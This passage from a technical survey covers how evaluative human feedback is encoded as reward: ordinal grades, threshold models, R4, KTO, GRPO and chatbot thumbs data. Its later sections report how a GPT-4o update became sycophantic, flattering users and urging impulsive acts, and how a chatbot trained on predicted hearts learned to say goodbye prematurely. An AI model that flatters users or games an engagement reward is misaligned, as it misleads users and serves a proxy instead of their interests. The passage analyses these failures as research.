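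Comparing outcomes by order, without numerical rewards, still trades deaths against cures. If doing nothing leaves every patient unchanged, a treatment is preferred to doing nothing whenever it cures more patients than it kills. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that their basic rule would accept a treatment that kills 49% of patients and cures the rest. An agent that scored a cure as +1, no change as 0 and a death as −1 would make the same choice in this comparison.

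Their remedy is to compare treatments in two stages. The agent first looks only at deaths and discards any treatment that does significantly worse than the best one. It then compares the remaining treatments on all outcomes. In simulations with 500 patients and four treatments, this rule lost an average of 2.4 patients and the basic rule lost about 40, each at its safest setting. A standard learner that averages numbers lost about 42.

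The numerical learner's rewards were poorly chosen, though. Death counted as 0, perfect health as 1, and the best safe treatment as 0.7. The most tempting treatment killed 20% of patients and gave the others perfect health, so it averaged 0.8. If death had counted as −10, that treatment would have averaged −1.2, and a numerical learner would have avoided it too. The order of the outcomes doesn't show that death is far worse than anything else. The two-stage rule succeeds because the designer has added that information.

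#### Boldness and caution

Joppen and Fürnkranz developed the rule for programs that plan by simulating many possible futures. In a platform game, jumping over a gap usually gains ground but is sometimes fatal. A program that averages the outcomes may stand still, while one that compares them by order jumps if the result is better more often than it is worse. On seven video games with four computing budgets each, the order-based program ranked 1.6 on average among five programs, against 2.5 for the ordinary version. All the scores came from the games, so the tests involved no human judgement.

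The rule can also make an agent too cautious. In an earlier paper with the same title, Joppen and Fürnkranz (2019) compare an action that scored 0.1, 1 and 0.1 with one that scored 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. The first has the higher average, but the second scores higher in two-thirds of the comparisons. The rule gives little weight to rare successes, such as the first action's score of 1, just as it gives little weight to rare disasters.

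### Order over many steps

Zap and colleagues extended the rule to tasks in which actions have later consequences. For each action in each state, their agent estimates how many times each grade will follow, with later grades discounted. When an action receives a grade, the new target is one count of that grade plus the discount factor γ times the counts expected from the best next action. The agent then converts the counts into shares and picks the action most likely to beat the others. In the deep version, a separate neural network predicts the counts for each action.

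Using shares removes the incentive to stay in some positive circuits. Suppose the corridor robot is one step from its goal, and the trainer calls forward steps "good" and backward steps "ok". With γ at 0.99, pacing back and forth brings about half of each grade, while entering the goal brings only "good". The robot therefore enters, whereas an agent that added up reward would keep pacing. But shares don't reflect how much of each grade the robot receives, so if the trainer calls every step around a loop "good", the loop ties with reaching the goal.

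Zap and colleagues tested their agents on cart pole and on Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part pendulum up to a target height. They derived the grades from each task's known rewards, so again no people took part. They compared the ordinal agents with standard ones that used either the original rewards or altered ones:

| Task and method | Short training | Long training |
|---|---|---|
| Cart pole, table | ordinal best | ordinal reached the top score sooner than either standard agent |
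| Cart pole, neural network | ordinal level with original rewards, altered rewards much worse | all three about level |
| Acrobot, table | original rewards best | ordinal about level with original rewards, altered rewards worse |
| Acrobot, neural network | original rewards best | ordinal about level with original rewards, altered rewards worse |

In the longest neural-network runs on Acrobot, the ordinal agent succeeded almost every time, while the agent with altered rewards succeeded about 60% of the time. The ordinal agent needed about twice as much computing time.

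These results show that an agent can learn from the order of rewards without losing much performance, at least on two simple tasks. They are weaker evidence that using order solves the problem of how to space the grades. The researchers altered the rewards by subtracting the lowest one and dividing by 100, which leaves the relative gaps between them unchanged. The standard agents therefore did worse because of the new scale and zero point, and the experiment didn't test the effect of a badly placed middle grade.

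### When preferences go in circles

With three grades, comparing actions by order always gives a consistent ranking. An action beats another exactly when it has the higher value of

(share of "good" − share of "bad") / (1 + share of "ok")

With four grades, this can break down:

| Action | Very bad | Bad | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| B | 0 | 60% | 0 | 40% |
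| C | 40% | 0 | 0 | 60% |

Action A beats B with probability 0.6, B beats C with probability 0.52, and C beats A with probability 0.6. Whichever action the agent picks, another beats it more often than not.

Joppen and Fürnkranz work around this problem with the Borda score, a measure from voting theory that averages an action's probability of winning over all its rivals. A scores 0.50, B 0.46 and C 0.54, so the agent picks C. But if A becomes unavailable, the agent switches to B, because B beats C, even though it wasn't going to take A anyway. This can't happen to an agent that gives each action a fixed average.

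*Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) examines such problems more generally and identifies cases where no numerical reward can represent the given order. This gives designers a reason to use few grades or to assume that some underlying quantity produces them.

### Bands on a hidden scale

Threshold models assume that the trainer has a hidden value for each action and that each grade covers a range of these values. The designer sets only the order of the ranges and can fit their boundaries to the trainer's own ratings.

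Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022), in *POLAR*, include a model of this kind in a toolbox for tuning robots to a person's liking. If v is the hidden value, the probability of a grade is

P(grade) = g((upper boundary − v)/c) − g((lower boundary − v)/c)

where g(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c measures how noisy the ratings are. Suppose "ok" covers the band from 0 to 2, c is 0.5, and an action has a value of 1.5. The trainer then says "bad" with probability 0.05, "ok" with probability 0.68 and "good" with probability 0.27. A stricter trainer would have a higher boundary for "good" and give the same action that grade less often.

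The gap between grades now depends on the ratings and on the assumed noise. If a trainer often wavers between "ok" and "good" for the same action, the model places that action's hidden value near the boundary between the two grades. The model treats the grades as ordered categories when it estimates the hidden values, but those values are numerical, and the agent maximises them like any other reward.

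Tucker and colleagues also accept comparisons between two behaviours and suggestions for improvement. They recommend assuming that grades are noisier than comparisons or suggestions, because earlier studies had found people's numerical scores less reliable than their comparisons.

#### Rating-based reinforcement learning

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to short clips of behaviour. A neural network predicts a reward for every step, and these rewards give the clip's predicted return. The method rescales the returns to a 0–1 range and divides that range into one band per grade.

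The method sets the boundaries according to how often the trainer uses each grade. If a trainer has rated three clips "bad", five "ok" and two "good", the method sorts the ten clips by predicted return, from lowest to highest. It then puts one boundary between the third and fourth clips and the other between the eighth and ninth. A generous trainer therefore gets a wide band for "good" without the designer adjusting anything.

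The probability that a clip with predicted return R gets a grade with band L to U is proportional to

e^(−k(R − L)(R − U))

where a larger k means less noise. With boundaries at 0.3 and 0.8, k = 20 and R = 0.5, the probabilities are about 0.04 for "bad", 0.95 for "ok" and 0.01 for "good". Training adjusts the network to make the trainer's actual grades more probable.

White and colleagues first tested the method with a program as the rater, which assigned grades by dividing the known reward into equal bands. On a simulated walker, more grades worked better, and learning from five or six grades beat learning from comparisons between pairs of clips. On a simulated four-legged robot, two or three grades also beat comparisons, but adding more reduced performance. The researchers suspect that the program's boundaries between grades were poorly placed. They also ran tests with people, who found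 rating less demanding and less frustrating than comparing pairs.

*Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (2025) criticises the method's training loss for treating the grades as unrelated classes and ignoring that 3 is closer to 4 than to 1. This is only partly right. The loss uses only the probability of the grade the trainer gave, but that probability falls as the predicted return moves away from the grade's band, so a bigger mistake usually increases the loss more. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2025) suggests also using the ratings to steer the policy directly, pushing it further from clips with lower grades.

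#### Ranking without boundaries: R4

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) object in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the loss pulls all clips with the same grade towards the middle of that grade's band. If a trainer's "ok" clips range from barely acceptable to nearly good, the loss penalises a reward model that reproduces this range.

Their method, R4, needs no boundaries. It draws one clip from each grade and ranks the clips by predicted return. The loss is the average squared difference between each clip's rank and its grade. If three clips have grades 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. It drops to 0 when the order is right. R4 uses a smoothed form of ranking because whole-number ranks give no useful gradient for training the neural network.

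Kharyal and colleagues prove that, if the ratings contain no errors and the network can represent the trainer's true reward, R4's best solutions are exactly the reward functions that rank every higher-graded clip above every lower-graded one. No method could narrow down this set without extra assumptions. But many very different reward functions may satisfy this condition, and they can lead to different policies.

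The proof for noisy ratings again treats the grades as equally spaced, because the loss is lowest when a clip's rank matches its average grade number. A clip that gets "good" (2) half the time and "bad" (0) half the time should therefore rank equal to one that always gets "ok" (1). R4 still recovers the right order if better clips get higher grades on average.

When programs supplied the ratings, agents trained with R4 learned faster or performed better than those trained with White and colleagues' method on all three tasks where both used the same fixed set of clips. R4 was also tested against four other methods, three of which learn from comparisons, on six further tasks where ratings arrived during training. It learned significantly faster than these methods on three of the tasks and reached higher final returns on four.

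### Grades generated by a program

Two other 2025 papers used only simulated ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) consider a trainer who gives one score at the end of each episode. This suits tasks such as stacking books, where it is easier to judge the result than each movement. Their agent learns how likely each score is and maximises the expected score, so it treats grades as equally spaced quantities.

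Elahi and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero as it completes more episodes. They tested the agent on an eight-by-eight grid, where it had to collect three coins and reach a goal. It learned with both four and six levels of feedback, but more slowly when they replaced some scores with random ones. They didn't compare these scales with two-level feedback. Training took 6,000 episodes, far more than a person would want to score.

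In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared ratings from 1 to 10 with five other kinds of feedback, including comparisons and demonstrations. They produced the ratings by dividing the known returns into ten equal bands and trained a model to predict the rating as a number. With error-free feedback, several types were competitive across the ten test environments, and descriptions of groups of similar situations generally worked best. Equal bands suit a model that treats ratings as quantities because each extra point stands for the same amount of reward, which may not be true of people's ratings.

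### How people use a scale

Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, compared the two kinds of feedback with 90 workers on Mechanical Turk. The workers watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of them rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred, which the researchers didn't reveal, so they could check whether people agreed with themselves:

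| Feedback | What counts as agreement | Self-agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | same answer | 76.3% |
| 0 to 10 | same number | 25.2% |
| 0 to 10 | within 1 point | 58.2% |
| 0 to 10 | within 2 points | 77.7% |

Allowing a two-point difference is less generous than it may seem. People who picked numbers evenly at random would be that close only about 40% of the time, while people choosing "good" or "bad" at random would agree 50% of the time. People don't use a scale evenly, however, so agreement by luck was probably more common than 40%. A two-point difference also matters more in some parts of the scale than in others. A change from 8 to 10 is harmless if both count as approval, but a change from 4 to 6 may turn disapproval into approval.

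People using the 0-to-10 scale also differed more from one another. A typical participant's ratings differed significantly from those of 84% of the others, compared with 58% for the two buttons. When people rated a second time, 27 of the 45 using the scale gave significantly different ratings, compared with 15 of the 45 using buttons. This may be partly because a scale makes changes easier to detect. Despite this variation, Yu and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of feedback tracked the value, rank or advantage of the robot's actions. The scale took people almost no extra time.

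#### Correcting the scale

Yu and colleagues then built a filter, STEADY, which turns each score into approval or disapproval with a weight. It sorts a person's scores into a high group and a low group, placing each new score in whichever group keeps the two furthest apart. For someone who mostly gives 7s and 9s, a 5 may count as disapproval. The weight is larger when a score is further from the opposite group. This treats the size of a score as confidence and lets methods designed for two buttons use a scale.

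The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each participant's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Returns could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.22 more than those trained with two buttons and 5.12 more than those trained on the raw scores minus 5, and both differences were statistically significant. Counting scores above 5 as approval did about as badly as using the raw scores, and comparing each score with the person's recent average did worse.

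Going by these averages, uncorrected scores did slightly worse than buttons, so the benefit came from the correction. This is the most direct evidence that extra grades from people can improve learning, but it comes from one easy task with recorded clips. The participants never saw the robot respond to their feedback, so the study doesn't show how they would use a scale while teaching.

#### Letting people choose their grades

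Kharyal and colleagues let people choose how many grades to use. Eight participants rated clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, a one-legged hopping robot, or both. They could add a new grade if they saw something better or worse than their scale allowed. Participants used between 4 and 12 grades, averaging 6.2 for the arm and 6.6 for the hopper. They gave some grades to only one clip, and often gave different grades to clips with similar returns under the task's own reward.

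With 100 ratings from each person, R4 clearly outperformed White and colleagues' method:

| Task | Return with R4 | Return with White and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| Hopping robot | 1,410 | 724 |

The participants reported a low workload, averaging about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. But most had a background in AI or machine learning, and the instructions told them which behaviours to prefer. The study is good evidence that R4 works with uneven, personal scales. It doesn't show that the extra grades were worth having, because nobody rated the same clips with only two grades.

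### When extra grades are worth the noise

Extra grades are most useful when the trainer would approve of several actions but prefers some of them. Suppose a trainer approves of two routes 95% of the time each, but calls the better one "very good" 70% of the time and the other 40%. With only two buttons, no number of responses would show which route is better. With the extra grade, about eight ratings of each route are enough to pick the better one roughly nine times in ten. In the dog-and-rat game, only one direction is right, so an extra grade could add little except the trainer's confidence.

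The right number of grades also depends on the pace of the task. A person who watches a whole clip before responding has time to choose among several grades, and a two-grade response would give only one bit of information for that time. A trainer pressing keys while a robot moves several times a second doesn't have time to choose a grade, so two buttons are safer.

A designer also needs enough ratings from each person to learn how that person uses the scale. Pooling raw scores from many people would treat one trainer's 6 for a success the same as another's 6 for a failure. If each person gives only a few responses, two clearly labelled buttons are likely to be more reliable.

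The evidence doesn't settle how many grades to offer. Different numbers worked best in White and colleagues' two simulated tasks, and Ho and colleagues' trainers mostly used the five marked points on a continuous slider. Three to six grades with descriptive labels seems a reasonable starting point. The designer can merge grades later if the agent learns better with fewer, but can't recover distinctions that the trainer had no way to express.

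## Learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down on language model answers

A chatbot user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer is giving evaluative feedback. The conversation so far is the state, the answer is the action, and a rating normally concerns that one answer. The dog in Loftin and colleagues' game had a single trainer who saw every run, but a chatbot has many users who each rate a few answers at most. A developer therefore can't work out each user's feedback strategy as I-SABL does.

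### Who clicks

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about one message in a thousand gets one.

The people who respond are also unusual. Most are either delighted or, more often, annoyed, as Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out. They cite a deployed system whose ratings suggested that 34% of its answers were satisfactory, when the corrected estimate was 83%. A gap that large appears if dissatisfied users click about 9.5 times as often as satisfied ones:

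0.83/(0.83 + 0.17 × 9.5) ≈ 0.34

We can't tell from the counts alone how often satisfied and dissatisfied users click. Suppose 1,000 answers receive 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down. We would see these counts if 800 answers were satisfactory and 1% of satisfied users and 8% of dissatisfied users clicked. We would also see them if only 333 answers were satisfactory and 2.4% of both groups clicked.

Morandi and Viswanathan simulated biased ratings on a public dataset in which GPT-4 had scored the answers. The plain average missed the true share of good answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their method groups conversations by topic and estimates response rates for each group. It missed by 4 to 13 points when they supplied rough assumptions about those rates, while similar models without such assumptions missed by 22 to 33. They say an operator can get the assumptions from the feedback itself,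 using how often thumbs-up arrive and how far thumbs-down outnumber them. In the example above, though, both figures are the same in the two stories, so an operator would need another check to tell them apart, such as asking a random sample of users.

An inaccurate average rating matters less for training a model than for reporting its quality. If 1% of satisfied users click thumbs-up, whichever answer they received, answers that satisfy more people still get more thumbs-up. Training goes wrong when some kinds of answer attract clicks for reasons unrelated to their quality.

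### Predicting a reaction and using it as reward

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an answer would get a heart, and then used its prediction as reward. They labelled each answer 1 if it had received a heart and 0 otherwise, including when the user gave no feedback. They oversampled answers with hearts to make up 10% of their million examples, which raises the predictions but shouldn't change their order. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

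The reward for hearts then had to compete with two others, for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). Han and colleagues tried three weights for hearts and tested each version on at least a million live prompts:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
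| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

With only one kind of positive reaction, the designer doesn't have to decide how much better a heart is than a thumbs-up, but still has to choose how much helpfulness to give up for more hearts. The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms, from 1 heart per thousand messages to 1.28.

The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The version with the higher weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

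This failure is easier to understand if the prediction is split in two:

P(heart) = P(user is satisfied) × P(user reacts, if satisfied)

Suppose a useful answer satisfies 90% of users, and 0.1% of those satisfied users leave a heart. A premature farewell satisfies 60% of users, and 0.2% of those leave a heart. The chance of a heart is then 0.09% for the useful answer and 0.12% for the farewell, so an agent that maximises predicted hearts chooses the farewell.

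Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, estimate the two factors separately. Their example is a user who copies an answer. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy friendly conversation, however much they enjoyed it. If q is the probability that the user is satisfied and t the probability that a satisfied user would act on it, the probability that a user who copied nothing was nevertheless satisfied is

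q(1 − t)/(1 − qt)

With q = 0.8, this is 0.67 for a factual answer with t = 0.5, and 0.79 for conversation with t = 0.05. Silence is therefore evidence against the factual answer but barely changes the estimate for conversation. What silence implies similarly depends on a trainer's feedback strategy.

The method produced more accurate reward models than competing methods on three public datasets, but Wang and colleagues simulated the users' behaviour. Their proof that the method is unbiased also assumes that its estimates of these probabilities are correct. Copies reveal only the product of q and t, so an answer with q = 0.8 and t = 0.05 looks the same as one with q = 0.05 and t = 0.8. As with the 24 clicks, telling them apart requires information besides the feedback.

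### KTO: good and bad labels without pairs

Developers usually train language models on comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), for example, adjusts the model to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one. A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, with no rejected answer to compare it with. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that needs only a good or bad label on each answer, and later work on unpaired labels often builds on it.

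KTO starts by measuring how much more likely the model has become to give the answer since training began:

r = ln(probability under the current model / probability under the starting model)

It compares r with a reference point z₀, which is the average of r over the answers the current model would write. The loss for one labelled answer is

λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀))) if the label is good

λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))) if the label is bad

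Here σ is the S-shaped function written as g in the POLAR formula, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 5, r = 15 and both weights at 1, the loss is 0.27 if users liked the answer and 0.73 if they didn't. Training reduces the loss by raising the answer's probability in the first case and lowering it in the second.

KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO's reference point, z₀, discourages the model from making a liked answer more probable by drifting away from the starting model in general, because that drift also raises z₀ and the loss barely improves. Computing z₀ exactly would require generating many new answers, so Ethayarajh and colleagues approximate it by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt. Unlike the moving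 standard in COACH, z₀ measures how far the model has drifted and doesn't follow changes in what users expect.

A label has the most influence when r equals z₀. When β is 0.1 and r is 50 below z₀, a thumbs-up has about one thirty-eighth as much influence. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as protection against mistaken labels, but admit that the method may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

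#### The two weights

KTO doesn't assign a reward to thumbs-up, but λ_D and λ_U bring back the question of how much an approval should count against a disapproval. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

λ_D × (number of good labels) / (λ_U × (number of bad labels))

lies between 1 and 1.5. For 8 thumbs-up and 16 thumbs-down, with λ_U at 1, that means a λ_D between 2 and 3. They suggest giving the bad labels more total weight when avoiding harm matters most, as in preventing toxic answers.

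The choice of λ_D has large effects. In one set of tests, raising it from 1 to 2 lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 53.5 to 43.0, and lowering it to 0.5 cut the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 30.5. When the labels come from real users, the numbers of good and bad labels also depend on which users choose to rate answers. Reweighting can balance the totals, but it can't supply ratings for the kinds of answers that users didn't rate.

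KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Plain numerical rewards worked nearly as well. A version of a standard reinforcement learning method that gave good answers +1 and bad ones −1 matched DPO on every model except the largest, although it was sensitive to its settings. Most of the labels came from splitting comparisons into one good and one bad answer. KTO still beat DPO when Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, so it doesn't need both answers from a comparison. But these labels came from datasets built for training, so the results don't show how well KTO would work with feedback from the few users who choose to click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

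### Reading the user's next message

Users who never click may still show what they thought of an answer by thanking the chatbot, correcting it or asking again. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, used such reactions to train a model that played a game with people. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes. The person described three to five of them, often over several messages, and the model had to select exactly those. After each round of games, the original version of the model classified the person's next message after each selection as positive, neutral or negative. Training used no labels from annotators or a stronger model.

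Chen and colleagues tried three ways of learning from these labels. The simplest was to imitate positively received actions and discard everything else. Another gave rewards of 1 for positive, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for negative. They reduced the weight of negative labels further as the action became less likely, because the penalty could otherwise grow without limit. The third was KTO, which skipped neutral responses.

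They also compared three-way labels with a two-way version that had no neutral category and told the model to lean towards negative when unsure. All six variants started from a success rate of 31.4%. After three rounds of training, with about 330 games per variant in each round, the success rates were:

| Learning method | Two-way labels | Three-way labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating approved actions | 78.7% | 74.0% |
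| Rewards | 70.7% | 70.3% |
| KTO | 46.9% | 66.1% |

The best variant continued for three more rounds and reached a success rate of 81.9%. Chen and colleagues redeployed the untrained model at the end, and it still succeeded in only 33% of games, so the improvement didn't come from people getting better at giving instructions.

Learning from approval alone worked best, although it used the least feedback. Chen and colleagues explain that the model can choose among many actions, and a disapproval rules out one without showing which of the others is right. In the dog's task, by contrast, a single disapproval removes one of four directions. The three-way labels were slightly more accurate but marked more approved actions as neutral, and the researchers found that the benefit of having more examples outweighed the extra errors. The gap between 78.7% and 74.0% is small enough to be due to chance.

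Chen and colleagues' results are good evidence that a model can learn from conversational reactions, but they aren't a controlled comparison of the encodings. The team retrained the other variants from scratch each round but continued training KTO from its previous version. When the two-way KTO model began producing nonsensical actions, they changed its weights from 4 and 1 to 1 and 1 for the third round. They also tried only −0.1 as the value for disapproval.

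#### Ordinary conversations

Reactions in chat logs are far noisier than those in the game. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used KTO to train two models on positive and negative reactions from two large collections of real conversations. On a set of short questions, one model improved clearly and the other hardly changed. On longer and harder questions, the second model's score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with one collection and to 21.3 with the other.

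The labels may partly explain the poor results. A language model had classified the reactions, and on fully annotated conversations it correctly distinguished positive, negative and no feedback only 55% of the time. Another possible reason is that other models wrote the answers in the logs, so the feedback concerned mistakes that the models being trained might not have made.

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) had more success with one of the same collections. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. Most of the neutral ones were new requests. The researchers sorted reactions into five grades, moved some neutral ones that came close to praise into the positive group, and dropped the other neutral ones. They trained a reward model on the four remaining grades.

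Their training method uses only the order of the grades, much like the threshold models for robot trainers. But the model scores an answer by its expected grade, with the grades numbered 1 to 4, so using that score as a reward assumes the grades are equally spaced. Smaller details of labelling may matter more than this assumption. On standard tests the model was comparable to ones trained on human comparisons, but without one correction it did very badly at recognising when a chatbot should refuse a request.

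Users often complain about a refusal even when it is justified. The researchers used a language model to find such complaints and relabelled about 572 of the 186,000 examples. With this correction, the reward model chose a justified refusal 90.4% of the time, up from 28.5%. However, it chose a helpful answer to an ordinary request only 72% of the time, down from 97%.

### Ratings within a group of answers

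In one common setting, the numbers chosen for approval and disapproval make no difference at all. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has a model write several answers to the same prompt, rates each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a share p of the answers earns approval, worth a, and the rest earn disapproval, worth b, with a greater than b. Then

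average = b + p(a − b)

standard deviation = (a − b)√(p(1 − p))

An approved answer is (1 − p)(a − b) above the average, and a disapproved one is p(a − b) below it. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a − b and leaves

√((1 − p)/p) for approval

−√(p/(1 − p)) for disapproval

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives these values for rewards of 1 and 0, but they are the same for +1 and −1 or for 100 and 99:

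| Share approved | Approved answer | Disapproved answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0.875 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

The rarer response in the group always gets the larger number.

A third value for silence breaks the result. Take a group with two approvals at +1, one disapproval at −1 and one unrated answer:

| Value of silence | Approved | Unrated | Disapproved |
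|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | −1.68 |

Changing silence from 0 to 0.5 turns mild discouragement of the unrated answer into mild encouragement.

Standardising involves a choice even with only two responses. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that, in large groups, standardising amounts to maximising 2 arcsin(√p) for each prompt instead of the approval rate p. Raising the approval rate from 95% to 96% then counts more than twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains. The size of each update then depends again on the distance between the numbers assigned to thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

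Subtracting the average also wastes any group in which all answers have the same label, because they all end up at 0. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that this happened in 69% of the recorded groups in one training run with groups of four. Using +1 and −1 without subtracting anything gave a final score 45.4 percentage points higher than Dr. GRPO. With groups of eight, the gap was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%. The labels in these experiments showed whether an answer was correct, so the experiments did not test how either method handles users' tastes or missing feedback.

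Users rarely rate several answers to the same prompt. A user normally sees only one, and if one answer in a thousand gets a rating, a prompt will almost never have eight rated answers. A developer can create a group of rated answers by having a reward model predict the ratings, but the predictions take many values rather than two. Standardising them removes a common scale or offset but leaves any distortion in their spacing.

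### GPT-4o and the limits of approval

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes thumbs data as one of several likely causes of the sycophancy in a GPT‑4o update. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable answers. A shorter OpenAI post from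 earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that measures thumbs-up can hardly detect flattery caused by training on thumbs-up, because flattery earns more thumbs-up in the trial too.

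This was partly a matter of encoding, because the thumbs signal was weighted relative to the main reward, and the main reward might have stayed dominant if that weight had been smaller. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the weight or how it converted thumbs into reward, so outsiders can't tell how much a different encoding would have helped.

The other part is that users approved of answers that weren't good for them, and no way of encoding their feedback can fix that. Suppose ten people show a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. Nine approve of an answer that praises the plan, and only four approve of one that points out the flaw. With rewards of +1 and −1, the flattering answer averages 0.8 and the honest one −0.2. Imitating approved answers gives the model nine examples of flattery and four of honesty. With C at 0.8, Advise assigns a probability above 99.99% to flattery being right and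 6% to honesty being right. Everyone rated both answers, so correcting for missing ratings changes nothing, and more ratings in the same proportions would move Advise's probabilities even closer to 100% and 0%.

Errors in how feedback is encoded need different fixes from errors in users' approval itself. Meta's repeated goodbyes were at least partly an encoding error, because the reward treated the chance of a reaction as a measure of an answer's quality. A better model of when people react could reduce them. The approval itself is wrong when users complain about justified refusals, or when they praise a chatbot after talking it into answering a harmful request, which Liu and colleagues found. Fixing these errors takes a judgement from outside the ratings, such as the check on refusals in *WildReward* or Meta's separate safety reward.

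After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly with long-term satisfaction in mind. A rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on a user's first day was associated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. Retention is a better guide than a click if people stop using a chatbot that has given them bad advice, but people who enjoy flattery may keep returning for it.

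## Comparing the encodings and checking the one chosen

A designer who records every press and silence can train an agent on the same record several times, with a different encoding each time. If the resulting policies differ, the designer has to find out which encoding fits the trainer.

### One log, several answers

Suppose an agent has tried two actions in the same situation. Action A received 2 approvals and 6 silences, and action B received 3 approvals and 1 disapproval.

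The silence-aware scores below use Loftin and colleagues' model with ε = 0.05 and the same two trainers as before. An approval adds 2.94 and a disapproval subtracts 2.94. A silence subtracts 1.82 for the reward-focused trainer and adds 1.82 for the punishment-focused one.

| Encoding | Action A | Action B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, ignoring silence | 2/2 = 1 | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 | A |
| Average, counting silence as 0 | 2/8 = 0.25 | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 | B |
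| Approvals minus disapprovals | 2 − 0 = 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | tie |
| Silence-aware, reward-focused trainer | 2 × 2.94 − 6 × 1.82 ≈ −5.0 | 2 × 2.94 ≈ 5.9 | B |
| Silence-aware, punishment-focused trainer | 2 × 2.94 + 6 × 1.82 ≈ 16.8 | 2 × 2.94 ≈ 5.9 | A |

Because the labels tie, the silence-aware model's choice depends only on whether this trainer ignores correct actions more often than incorrect ones.

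The totals also leave out the order of the responses, which affects TAMER's predictions. With a table of predictions starting at 0 and a step size of 0.2, A ends at 0.36. B ends at 0.39 if its disapproval came first, so the agent picks B, and at 0.19 if it came last, so the agent picks A.

The silence-aware scores imply too much certainty. For the reward-focused trainer, B's lead of 10.9 corresponds to odds of about 54,000 to 1, but only because the model treats the six silences as separate judgements. If the trainer was on the phone for five of them, only one counts, and the odds fall to about 6 to 1. The reward-focused settings also fit the log poorly. Under them, eight tries of a wrong action would produce exactly two approvals and six silences about 2% of the time, and eight tries of a correct action would do so less than 0.02% of the time. This suggests that the settings are wrong or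 that the trainer's habits changed.

### What each encoding needs

| Encoding | Assumption about the trainer | What it must be told or estimate | Silence | Can it look ahead? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
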